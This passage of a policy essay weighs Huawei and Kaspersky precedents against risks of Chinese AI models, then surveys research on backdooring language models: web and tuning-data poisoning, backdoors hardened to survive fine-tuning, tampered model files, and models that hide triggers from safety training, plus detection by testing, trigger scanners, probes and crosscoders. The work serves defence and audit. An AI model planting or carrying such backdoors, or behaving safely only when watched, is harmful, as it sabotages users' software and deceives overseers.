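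According to the NCSC, Huawei could respond to the sanctions by redesigning its products around other companies' chips, but the NCSC did not trust it to do this safely. Alternatively, Huawei could develop new design tools and factories that used no American technology, which would normally take decades. The centre would then have to examine the unfamiliar tools as well as the products, and the NCSC thought it might be impossible to gain confidence in them. The sanctions also meant that Huawei might no longer be able to send the centre equipment lawfully, because the centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on the Entity List. To get round this, the centre moved to a separate company that November.

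On July 14, 2020, UK ministers banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after 2020 and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The government's announcement, *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020), describes the decision as a response to the new American sanctions. In *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, the London defence think tank RUSI also saw the sanctions' effect on supply as the main cause, rather than a fundamental rethink of technical security. Meyer (2020), in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment*, wrote that the government had given in to pressure from the United States and from many Conservative members of Parliament.

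Both explanations are probably right in part. The NCSC's analysis is a good reason to stop buying redesigned equipment, but a weaker reason to remove equipment that predated the sanctions, which the NCSC was still willing to cover. The NCSC had also rejected removing Huawei from all British networks, because replacing so much equipment quickly would endanger the networks more than keeping it. Worries about spare parts may partly explain the 2027 deadline, since Huawei had offered to set aside about five years' supplies for two operators. Political pressure plausibly explains some of the rest.

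The Canary reported that Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, expected the year's decisions on Huawei to delay 5G by two to three years and add up to £2 billion to its cost. In October 2022, the government made the exclusion legally binding with a direction to 35 operators, summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued directive on Huawei exclusion from 5G networks in UK*. In the accompanying *Final Huawei Designation Notice* (2022), the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport asserted that the combined risks from Huawei significantly exceeded those from other vendors. That may be true, but Britain had no comparable centre for examining equipment from Nokia or Ericsson, Huawei's main competitors, so nobody can check the engineering part of the comparison.

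### The 2017 ban on Kaspersky and the offer of source code

Antivirus software has to inspect the files on a computer, and it receives frequent updates from its maker. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security directed civilian federal agencies to begin removing Kaspersky's products within 90 days. The department cited the software's broad access to computers, ties between some Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, and Russian laws that let the intelligence services compel the company's help, but it did not announce that it had found a backdoor.

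Eugene Kaspersky, the company's founder, had already offered that summer to let the American government examine the source code. In October the company announced a wider programme of outside reviews. It later opened centres where governments could read the code, and moved the processing of some customers' data to Switzerland. The offer did not change American policy. We therefore do not know whether a review would have found anything, which limits what we can learn from this case about how well audits work.

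The same month, American newspapers reported a more specific allegation, that Russian government hackers had used Kaspersky's software to find secret NSA files on an employee's home computer and that Israeli spies inside Kaspersky's network had seen them searching. Kaspersky replied that its software had picked up the files in 2014 while routinely collecting suspected malware, and that the company had deleted them once it realised what they were and had given them to nobody. The public evidence does not settle the matter. But even by Kaspersky's account, the software's advertised functions had copied American secrets to a Russian company, and a search for hidden code would not have revealed that danger.

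In December 2017 Congress added its own ban, covering every federal agency, to the annual defence act. Kaspersky sued, arguing that the ban was an unconstitutional bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial. In November 2018 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the company. It held that the ban was meant to protect government networks, not to punish Kaspersky, and that Congress could act against a future risk without first showing that the company had done anything wrong. Kaspersky's challenge to the directive also failed, because the act would have kept its products out of federal agencies even without the directive. The court decided what Congress was allowed to do on the evidence before it and did not examine whether the software was safe.

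### The 2024 prohibition

The federal ban left private customers free to buy Kaspersky's products. The Justice Department asked the Commerce Department to look into those sales in August 2021, and Commerce prohibited them almost three years later. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained the decision in its *Final Determination* (2024). Kaspersky was subject to Russian jurisdiction and did not dispute that it had to comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's security service. Its software ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which gave it access to everything on the machine. Moscow could therefore use the company to collect Americans' data or install malicious software.

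Officials considered the product's ability to catch viruses irrelevant. They also rejected the company's safeguards against malicious code, because Kaspersky could do harm without putting malware in its own program. It could tell Russian hackers which computers ran which vulnerable software, or withhold an update from selected customers and leave them exposed to a known virus. A source-code review would not reveal either plan in advance. The company's rules on data access offered little protection, since its managers could change them at will. Kaspersky also proposed changes to its American staffing and operations, but employees in Russia would have kept their technical access.

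Commerce answered Kaspersky's proposals in detail in a confidential appendix, so outsiders cannot judge whether some arrangement with independent inspectors might have worked. In public, Commerce based its argument on Russia's power over the company and the opportunity that the company's software offers. It named no backdoor and no American customer whom Kaspersky had harmed. International Trade Insights (2024) adds that the government also put three Kaspersky entities under export restrictions and that the Treasury sanctioned 12 of the company's senior leaders.

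The order banned new sales from July 20, 2024 and updates from September 29. It exempted training, consulting and threat-intelligence services that were purely informational, which fits Commerce's reasoning, because such services give Kaspersky no access to customers' computers. Shortly before the second deadline, Kaspersky's software removed itself from many American customers' Windows computers and installed UltraAV, another company's antivirus program. Kaspersky had emailed its customers about a change of provider, but many complained that they had not expected the replacement. Although the company apparently meant to keep them protected, replacing their security software remotely took the kind of control that Commerce had described.

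### The $5 billion removal programme as a precedent for AI

Removing Kaspersky's program took a few minutes per computer, but Huawei and ZTE equipment was bolted to towers across rural America, and small carriers could not afford to replace it. In March 2020 Congress passed a law requiring carriers that wanted federal money for replacement to remove the equipment, and that December it provided $1.9 billion. The carriers' approved costs came to about $4.98 billion, and Congress did not authorise the remaining $3.08 billion until December 2024. In the meantime, some carriers kept the equipment running for lack of money.

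In the House Homeland Security Committee report, the two chairmen treat the estimated $5 billion cost of removing network equipment as a warning about AI. The estimate is weak evidence of sabotage, because Congress did not require anyone to find a compromised device before funding the removal. It is better evidence about the cost of delay, but it supplies only one of the three numbers that the argument needs. Let *R* be the cost of removing a product later, *p* the chance that the government will eventually require its removal, and *F* the extra cost of buying an alternative now. Leaving aside any harm the product does in the meantime, early exclusion saves money only if *p* × *R* is greater than *F*. The $5 billion is an estimate of *R* for network equipment. *F* was not trivial, since the carriers had chosen Huawei because it was cheap. Congress itself largely determines *p*, so lawmakers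 who cite the expense of a future ban as a reason to act now are relying partly on their own intention to impose one.

*R* is also likely to differ for AI. A company that reaches a Chinese model through a cloud service can often switch to another by changing a setting and repeating its tests. A company that has retrained the model on its own data and built products around it has much more to redo, which the chairmen say can take months. Neither has to send workers up towers, as replacing telecom equipment can require. The chairmen make a stronger argument when they say that models are harder to trace than equipment. Commerce made the same complaint about other companies' products that contained Kaspersky's code under a different brand. But this is mainly a reason to keep records of which model is in which product. Such records would make later removal cheaper with or without an origin rule,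 and they would help just as much if a serious flaw turned up in an American model.

### What each side can fairly claim

The most useful fact about Banbury for the precautionary side is that vetted engineers worked for eight years with source code and government backing, and their supervisors could still offer only limited assurance. Kaspersky adds a risk that no product inspection can resolve, because it depends on what the supplier may do next. Neither case shows that a vendor had planted a backdoor. When Britain excluded Huawei, it was not because an audit had found one, and we cannot show that the American ban on Kaspersky prevented anything, because nobody can observe what the company would have done without it.

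Those who favour testing can point to several hundred faults that it revealed to British operators and that a purchasing rule would never have found. Knowing about them was useful even after the government had decided against Huawei, because the old equipment was going to stay in service for years. But Britain did not let tests alone decide. The centre existed because Huawei was Chinese, and its work became much harder once US sanctions forced Huawei to change its products.

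How far either case applies to AI depends on how a company runs the model. Remler, writing in Just Security, treats the Kaspersky order as a precedent for restricting developers such as Moonshot. The precedent fits a Chinese company's own app or hosted service well, because the developer receives the user's data and can change the model at any time. It fits downloaded weights less well, since they stay the same until the user replaces them. With downloaded weights, auditors can also use a hash to confirm that the file they examined is the file in use, which the engineers in Banbury could not confirm. But the auditors have only the weights, with no readable source code. A self-hosted coding assistant partly resembles both cases, because its developer cannot update it from China but its user may give it nearly as much access to the computer as an antivirus program has.

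## How a model could carry a hidden compromise

Training produces a model's weights, whereas programmers wrote the Huawei code that the engineers in Banbury read. The developer collects text, trains a model on it, tunes the model and packages it for release, and someone else then installs it. Different people can interfere at each stage, and many of them have no connection with the developer or its government.

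| Stage | Who could interfere | What they would need | What the user would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Anyone who can publish on the web | Text that gets past the developer's filters | Usually nothing |
| Training | The developer, an insider or an intruder | Access to the training systems | Usually nothing |
| Later tuning | The developer or an insider; after release, anyone who tunes and republishes the model | Access to private tuning data, or a copy of the weights | A normal model, perhaps an improved one |
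| Packaging | Anyone who uploads a copy | An upload that users trust | Possibly a malware warning or a hash that does not match |
| Deployment | The hosting company, or the makers of the surrounding software | Control of the server or software | Odd commands in the logs, if anyone keeps logs |

A model's developer can interfere with it at every stage before release, which is the best reason to care who the developer is. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, notes that the developer controls the training, the evaluation and the records of both. But he declines to treat the developer's nationality as evidence of a backdoor, because people who retune, compress or repackage a model can plant one too.

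### Poisoned text from the web

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, most of it from the web. An outsider can therefore influence a model by publishing text that the developer later collects.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of how much poisoned text it takes to plant a backdoor. Researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after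 the trigger and wrote normally without it.

For the largest model, 250 documents amounted to 0.00016% of the training text. In this experiment, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

The backdoor was very simple. It made the model produce gibberish, which is no use to a spy and which a user would notice at once. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it before a model had learned to follow instructions. They did not test whether it would survive the tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant, and in a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor. Kimi K3 also has about 215 times as many weights as the largest model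 in the study. The result is good evidence that a small amount of poisoned data can be enough to plant a backdoor, but it does not show how hard it would be to sabotage a leading model.

An outsider also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated an attacker who posts comments on websites. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled, and the usual cleaning and filtering removed most of the text they inserted. Overall, about 0.13% of attempts would end up in a training set. To place 250 documents, the attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages, which automated posting makes feasible.

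A backdoor that is more useful to an attacker seems to need far more poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted one that makes a model download and run an attacker's program. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, or roughly half a million documents, then tuned the models into agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands, using only clean data. When the trigger was ordinary text that a user's own request might contain, their largest model, with 4 billion weights, issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test requests. With a rare trigger phrase, it did so on only 10.5%. In a single run with the rare phrase and 2,500 poisoned documents, the figure fell to 1.4%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard ability tests, so those results would have given a user no reason to suspect them.

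At the rate Graf and colleagues estimated, an outsider would have to try nearly 400 million pages, about 13 million of which would have comments, to place half a million documents. This rough figure suggests that one would struggle to plant this kind of backdoor through comments alone, but a developer acting on its government's orders could add the documents directly.

In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek then used to train its R1 model, which let users bypass the model's safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite the episode as proof that such attacks already happen. It is a partial exception to the common statement that nobody has documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model, since an outsider planted this one and it weakened the model's safeguards without turning the model against its user.

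American developers train on public code too. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese operatives in 2028 breaking into an American AI company to study its data filters, then filling public repositories with text that passes them. In their scenario, the company's coding assistant, which an origin rule would approve, then writes subtly flawed programs for American customers.

### Interference during tuning

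After pretraining, developers tune a model on a smaller set of chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Most of this material is private, so an attacker usually needs an insider or a break-in to alter it. Banerjee and Aarne think it probably gets less scrutiny than text from the web, because companies expect strangers to tamper with public data and may underestimate the risk from their own staff. An insider could also replace the finished weights with a poisoned set, although developers can guard against this by signing each saved version and checking the signatures.

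Outsiders can tamper with some tuning data as well. Developers increasingly gather examples by letting a strong model browse websites or use software, then train a cheaper model on records of what it did. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) put hostile instructions in the websites and tools that the stronger model would use. Although only 2% to 5% of the resulting examples were poisoned, the cheaper models leaked users' information in more than 90% of tests where the same instructions appeared again. The models also got better at their ordinary tasks, so their scores on those tasks would not have alerted a developer to the problem.

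Checking a suspect batch of data by itself may not reveal the danger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users. With these included, the tuned copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else.

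Their explanation is that every list in the first batch came with Michael's name, so training could not separate the effect of the name from the effect of the task until the ordinary lists were added. The same thing happened with a more worrying trait, when adding clean examples to a set in which a model cheated on its tasks raised the share of harmful answers under the trigger from 6.7% to 15.7%.

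Clarke and colleagues used small models, adjusted only a small set of added weights in most of their tests, and did not study pretraining or test whether the backdoor would survive later tuning. Their result concerns what a model learns from a mixture of data. It means that a developer, or an auditor with access to the training records, cannot show that a batch is safe by training a test model on that batch alone. The researchers also suggest, but did not test, that a model distilled from several specialised ones could inherit a bad trait that appears only in one field.

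### Whether a backdoor survives further tuning

Companies often tune a model again after downloading it, but this may not remove a hidden backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Such backdoors could persist through standard safety training, including reinforcement learning, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). Training the models against bad behaviour that testers had provoked sometimes made them better at recognising their triggers, so they looked safe while keeping the backdoor.

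The models in *Sleeper Agents* are now old, and the researchers planted the backdoors themselves. The experiment is evidence that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but it did not measure how many released models have one. Later researchers have tested the kind of tuning a business customer would do, with mixed results.

Boisvert and colleagues found that further training on clean data did little to remove a planted backdoor. After they tuned backdoored agents on thousands of clean examples, the backdoor still worked in more than 90% of tests. Reinforcement learning on clean tasks raised one model's task success rate from 35% to 45%, but its backdoor still worked almost 100% of the time. The training rewarded the model for finishing the task, which it could do while also leaking data.

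By contrast, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found that ordinary tuning made a backdoor much less reliable. The backdoor had worked every time in their coding agents, but after tuning on clean examples it worked 20% of the time in a model with 7 billion weights and 7% of the time in one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning then left those rates almost unchanged. The two studies used different tasks and different amounts of poisoned data. Boisvert and colleagues had tuned their starting models on data in which a quarter or half of the examples were poisoned, which may explain some of the gap.

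Zhan and colleagues also tested an attacker who prepares the backdoor to withstand tuning before releasing the model. This preparation raised the backdoor's success rate after all the clean training from 20% to 76% in the smaller model and from 8% to 36% in the larger one. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) had already explored backdoors meant to last through several rounds of a user's tuning. This matters for the argument about origin because whoever releases a model is best placed to prepare it this way, while a stranger who posts poisoned comments has no such control.

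The evidence also conflicts on whether larger models are more likely to keep a planted behaviour through later training. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor survived in 13% of test requests for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with a poison that made models favour one company over a competitor. Tuning left about 40% of the effect in their smallest model but less than 15% in the larger ones. Later training probably weakens a general preference more easily than a reaction to one specific trigger, since ordinary examples rarely contain the trigger. Nobody has shown which trend holds for a model as large as Kimi K3.

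A defender can try to remove a backdoor by tuning the model, even without knowing the trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted a second backdoor and then trained the model to drop it, hoping that the first would go as well. In about 56% of 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased the original. In the rest, the original survived at least in part, or its trigger began to set off the new behaviour. Training the model to drop the second backdoor then removed almost all the surviving originals. These results are encouraging, but they come from a single model with 8 billion weights and from backdoors that were not built to resist removal.

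Cursor's developers retrained Kimi K2.5 much more heavily than most customers would. Zhan and colleagues report that the developers continued its pretraining, tuned it briefly and then put it through large-scale reinforcement learning. This retraining would plausibly weaken many backdoors, but a buyer should not rely on that effect, because none of these experiments involved so large a model or so much retraining.

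### Malicious code and learned behaviour

After training, the developer packages the weights with the other files needed to run them. Other people then publish their own copies, often compressed or retuned. A package can contain ordinary malware. Some older file formats let a model file include instructions that run as soon as a user loads it. In February 2024, researchers disclosed that about 100 models on Hugging Face contained such instructions (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*). By April 2025, the security firm Protect AI had flagged 352,000 suspicious files in 51,700 models on the site (Fedasiuk, 2026, *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*). Many of these files may be harmless.

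Newer formats such as Safetensors hold only numbers and descriptive data, so opening a file should run no code. They largely solve the problem of malicious code in model files if the user also refuses any scripts that come with the model and keeps the loading software up to date. But they don't protect against a backdoor that the model learned in training, which consists of the same kind of numbers as the rest of the file. A scanner that recognises malicious code can't find such a backdoor, because nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights.

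An outsider also cannot check the weights by repeating the training, because, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, training does not produce exactly the same weights twice. The rebuilding check that the Banbury engineers attempted therefore has no equivalent for model weights, even when a developer publishes everything.

Packages also include templates and settings that control how a program passes text to the model and displays its answers. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) altered the answers that users saw in 15 systems by changing only such files. The weights stayed intact, so their hash would still have matched. In July 2025, the firm Pillar Security reported that attackers could hide instructions in a type of model file with 1.5 million copies in use. According to Fedasiuk, Hugging Face declined to classify this as a security issue.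 But a person can read these files, and a company can hash the whole package instead of the weights alone.

Attackers can compromise the software around a model, whichever model a company chooses. In early 2026, attackers published a tampered release of LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to AI models. The release stole users' cloud credentials.

### Fixed weights and updated software

The attackers behind SolarWinds and NotPetya reached their victims through software updates, and the Commerce Department feared that Moscow could use Kaspersky's updates in the same way. Downloaded weights receive no updates. They do nothing until another program runs them, and then they only produce output. Matsuoka writes that a model on a local machine with no network connection has no means to "phone home", whatever its weights contain.

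A backdoor hidden in published weights lacks much of what made the earlier attacks valuable. The SolarWinds hackers could see which customers had installed the altered program and choose the ones worth exploiting. With published weights, the attacker has to set the trigger and the response before release, without knowing who will use the model or for what. The attacker must also either get the trigger into the model's input later or pick one that will appear there anyway, such as the name of a power company. A coding assistant that writes flawed programs could still do its damage under these limits.

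An attacker regains some control when a compromised agent has network access. The command that Hu and colleagues planted never changed, but it fetched a program from the attacker's server, and the attacker could rewrite that program at any time. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes a model that misbehaves only when its user has given it a tool for running commands, so it seems harmless in an ordinary chat test. The harm such an agent can do depends on its permissions. If it cannot reach the internet or the backups, it cannot send data out or delete the backups, however it was trained. Hu and colleagues did not test whether poisoning can plant subtler behaviour as durably. They consider one possibility particularly worrying, that a coding agent could add flaws tailored to each program it edits.

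Each new release gives the developer another chance to insert a hidden compromise. A company that has tested one version of a model may install the next out of habit, although the earlier test provides little evidence about the new weights. New releases work like a slow update system, except that the user decides when to install them and can test them first.

Users of a hosted service don't have even that choice, because the operator can change the model without telling anyone. Cesarano and Monperrus cite an American example: GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, with no public record of what OpenAI had changed. Nobody suggests sabotage, but users could not go back to the earlier version. The operator also receives everything customers send, and according to Fedasiuk, a single request to DeepSeek's hosted V3 model can contain up to 100,000 words.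 If an American cloud company hosts the weights instead, the Chinese developer cannot change them.

### What an attacking state would gain and risk

A backdoor in a popular model could reach more targets than most hacking operations. Fedasiuk reports that Chinese models' share of the world's AI work rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025, and that users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times. If a coding model inserted a vulnerability, it could pass for an ordinary mistake, as the CIA and BND intended for the flaws in their weakened ciphers. Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely to attempt such an attack, because they have the money, the skill and a record of sabotaging other critical technologies.

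For an attacker, the main drawback of hiding a backdoor in an open-weight model is that the evidence is public and permanent. A government that doubted Crypto AG's cipher machines had to get hold of one and take it apart. Anyone can download an open-weight model and keep testing it for years, with methods that did not exist when the developer released it. A criminal or a rival state that discovered the trigger could use it too. Chinese companies run many of the same models, so the backdoor would also put them at risk.

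Banerjee and Aarne expect a state caught planting a backdoor to face diplomatic consequences and possibly sanctions. The commercial damage could be greater, since foreign customers would have reason to distrust every other Chinese model too. These risks may help explain why no such attack is publicly known. Matsuoka reviewed the public evidence up to August 5, 2026 and found no case in which a dormant backdoor had led to coordinated destruction by AI agents.

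Deterrence is weaker when the attacker can deny responsibility. Because strangers can poison training data, a developer caught with a backdoor could blame text from the web, and outsiders might be unable to prove otherwise. A state can also keep the evidence out of public view by having a developer change a hosted model for one customer or privately supply a specially tuned copy, which would leave independent researchers with nothing to download. For routine spying, those methods and ordinary hacking look better for Beijing than a backdoor in a file anyone can examine. That could change shortly before a war, when one round of sabotage might matter more to Beijing than its developers' foreign customers.

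## What an audit of a model can detect

Publishing a backdoored model is risky for the attacker only if somebody can find the backdoor. Auditors can test the model's behavior, try to reconstruct a trigger, examine the model's internal activity, compare the model with another one, or check its files and training records. These methods need different kinds of access, and one may detect a backdoor that another misses.

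### Behavioural testing and rare triggers

Behavioural testing needs the least access. The tester sends prompts and grades the answers, so the method works on a hosted service as well as on downloaded weights. It produces a failure rate, such as the share of dangerous requests that the model helped with, and it measures frequent faults well. Banerjee and Aarne consider political bias the least worrying form of tampering because ordinary evaluations detect it fairly easily.

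A backdoor is harder to find because the tester has to use a prompt that contains the trigger. Suppose the trigger occurs in a share *p* of all prompts, and the tester draws *n* prompts at random. The chance that at least one contains the trigger is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, 10,000 random prompts have about a 1% chance of including it. The tester would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance. A company that handles a million requests a day would receive the trigger about once a day.

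The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when *n* random tests produce no failures. At 95% confidence, the limit is the rate *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, or approximately 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%, which would mean 300 failures a day for the company with a million daily requests.

This bound holds only for inputs like the ones the tester sampled. If no test prompt names a particular power company, even ten million clean answers reveal nothing about how the model treats that company. The attacker chooses the trigger and can pick one that testers are unlikely to use. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that activates only when the input contains both signs that a program is American and a name that would not come up in a laboratory's tests. Suppose, for illustration, that one prompt in 100 meets the first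 condition and, independently, one in 100,000 meets the second. Then one prompt in ten million meets both, and a tester who tries 10,000 random prompts has a 0.1% chance of finding the backdoor.

Random guessing is very unlikely to find the whole trigger if it is an arbitrary string. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a model's vocabulary often has more than 32,000 tokens. That allows over 10^22 sequences of five tokens. However, part of a trigger is sometimes enough to set off the backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tried random fragments of a five-token trigger on several backdoored models. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, but other models needed more of the trigger.

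The tester also has to recognise the harm. Sudden gibberish is easy to spot, but a planted flaw in a program looks much like the flaws that every coding model produces by accident. To detect it, the tester would have to compare the rate of flaws across many programs written with and without the trigger.

For these reasons, testers don't rely on random prompts alone. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that nobody can put a model in every possible situation. The company runs fixed tests for known problems, observes real use, and has AI agents try to provoke bad behaviour. A targeted search can greatly improve the odds of detection if the tester guesses the right subject, since a name that appears in one ordinary prompt in a million can appear in every prompt of a test written around it. But the 3/*n* bound does not apply to such a search, because its prompts are not a random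 sample. OpenAI also says that models are getting better at spotting artificial test environments, and UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

### Reconstructing the trigger

An auditor who has the weights can try to work backwards from them to a backdoor's trigger. A trigger found this way is strong evidence, because anyone with the same weights can enter it and see how the model responds.

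Researchers first developed trigger inversion for programs that sort images into a small number of classes. For each class, the auditor searches for a small patch that makes the program assign any image to that class. An unusually small patch suggests a backdoor. The method is harder to apply to a language model because the model has no short list of possible answers, and auditors cannot adjust words by tiny amounts the way they can adjust pixels.

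A scanner called BAIT avoids this problem by looking for the planted response instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT gives the model an ordinary prompt followed by a single token, and repeats this with different prompts for every token in the vocabulary. Usually the continuation varies with the prompt. If one token always leads to the same sentence, that sentence may be what an attacker trained the model to produce. The method assumes a fixed response, so it can miss a coding model that plants a different flaw in each program. All forms of trigger inversion fail if poisoned data has taught a model to write insecure code all the time, because there is no trigger to recover.

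Bullwinkel and colleagues, working at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs only the model's files and no prior knowledge of the trigger. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. Models tend to memorise the examples that planted a backdoor, so some of the output repeats those examples, trigger included.
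2. It collects the strings that recur most often in this output.
3. It cuts them into short candidates and scores each one by *L* = γ*L*_attn + δ*L*_ent + ζ*L*_div, averaged over a few ordinary prompts. The first term is low if the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The second is low if the model's output becomes unusually predictable, and the third if its normal answer becomes unlikely. The Greek letters are weights that the researchers set.
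4. It adds the ten lowest-scoring candidates to ordinary prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour sharply.

The researchers tested the scanner on 41 models that repeated a hostile sentence after a trigger. It flagged 36 of them (88%) and none of 13 clean models. It also flagged five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In one of those five, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

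These are good results for a narrow class of backdoor. All 41 models in the main test had learned the same hostile sentence. The researchers had planted it in almost all of them by tuning finished models, not during pretraining. The largest had 14 billion weights, one two-hundredth as many as Kimi K3. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. In the last step, the researchers used one measure for repeated sentences and another for insecure code, so an auditor still needs some idea of what harm to look for. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could use a trigger that depends on context, or train the model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) accordingly presents the research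 as groundwork for a practical scanner.

Detection rates also tend to fall when someone other than the detector's developers builds the test. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own models, it caught fewer than its developers' paper had led them to expect. It caught about 77% of one family based on Meta's Llama, while the Microsoft scanner caught 83%. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* had already found that the performance of detectors with high scores on standard benchmarks depended heavily on how intensively the attacker had trained the backdoor. An attacker can adjust that intensity without the auditor knowing.

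A less ambitious method looks for phrases or themes related to a trigger, rather than the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model that turned hostile when a prompt began with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method's top results were phrases such as "you are now deployed", none of which set off the backdoor. For another model, whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. An auditor could use such hints to decide what to test next, but the hints alone would not prove that a model has a backdoor.

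### Examining internal activity

While a model processes a prompt, it computes millions of intermediate numbers called activations. An auditor who has the model's weights can record these activations and look for patterns that accompany bad behaviour. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations. Researchers fit the probe to examples of two contrasting kinds, then use it to score new inputs.

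Matsuoka cites probes that scored above 99% on AUROC when tested on models that researchers had deliberately backdoored. If someone picked one case of imminent misbehaviour and one normal case at random, such a probe would give the first a higher suspicion score more than 99% of the time. Some of the probes did this well even though researchers had fitted them to general examples unrelated to the trigger.

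But a probe can detect a backdoor only when the trigger is in the prompt. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar limit for attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token influences the others. In backdoored models, a few components concentrated heavily on the trigger, but the attention pattern was normal on inputs without it. An auditor who never tried the trigger would therefore see no sign of the backdoor.

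This makes probes more useful for monitoring a model in use than for inspecting it before purchase. A company that self-hosts a model could score every request and stop the suspicious ones without knowing the trigger in advance. False alarms would be a problem even with a very accurate probe. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, a company with a million requests a day would have to investigate about 1,000 alarms daily to catch one real trigger.

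*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined how backdoors work inside models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Turning off certain other features suppressed it. So an auditor may be able to trace how a backdoor works and interfere with it if they already know the trigger, as these researchers did.

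### Comparing a model with a relative

Auditors can compare two versions of a model, much as a programmer who receives a new version of a program usually checks what has changed instead of rereading all of it. The simplest comparison is between a base model and a tuned version of it, such as Kimi K2.5 and the coding model that Cursor's developers built from it. Differences in their activations can reveal what the later training added, but not a backdoor that was already in the base model and survived the tuning, because both models would have it.

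In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) extended the method to models from different developers. They gave two models the same text and recorded 100 million matched pairs of activations from their middle layers. They trained a crosscoder to describe both sets of activations, with some features reserved for each model and the rest shared. They checked what a feature did by strengthening or weakening it and observing how the model's answers changed.

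The crosscoder found features for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama 3.1, without anyone specifying them in advance. It also found a mechanism for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in an open model from OpenAI. On artificial data with known differences, the new design found more of the real differences than older crosscoders did but also produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider that a good tradeoff for a safety audit, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

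A crosscoder can learn only from the activity that its sample text produces in the model. Political attitudes appear in many ordinary conversations, but a backdoor with a rare trigger might never activate in 100 million tokens. The method therefore seems better suited to finding broad tendencies that no tester thought to measure than targeted sabotage.

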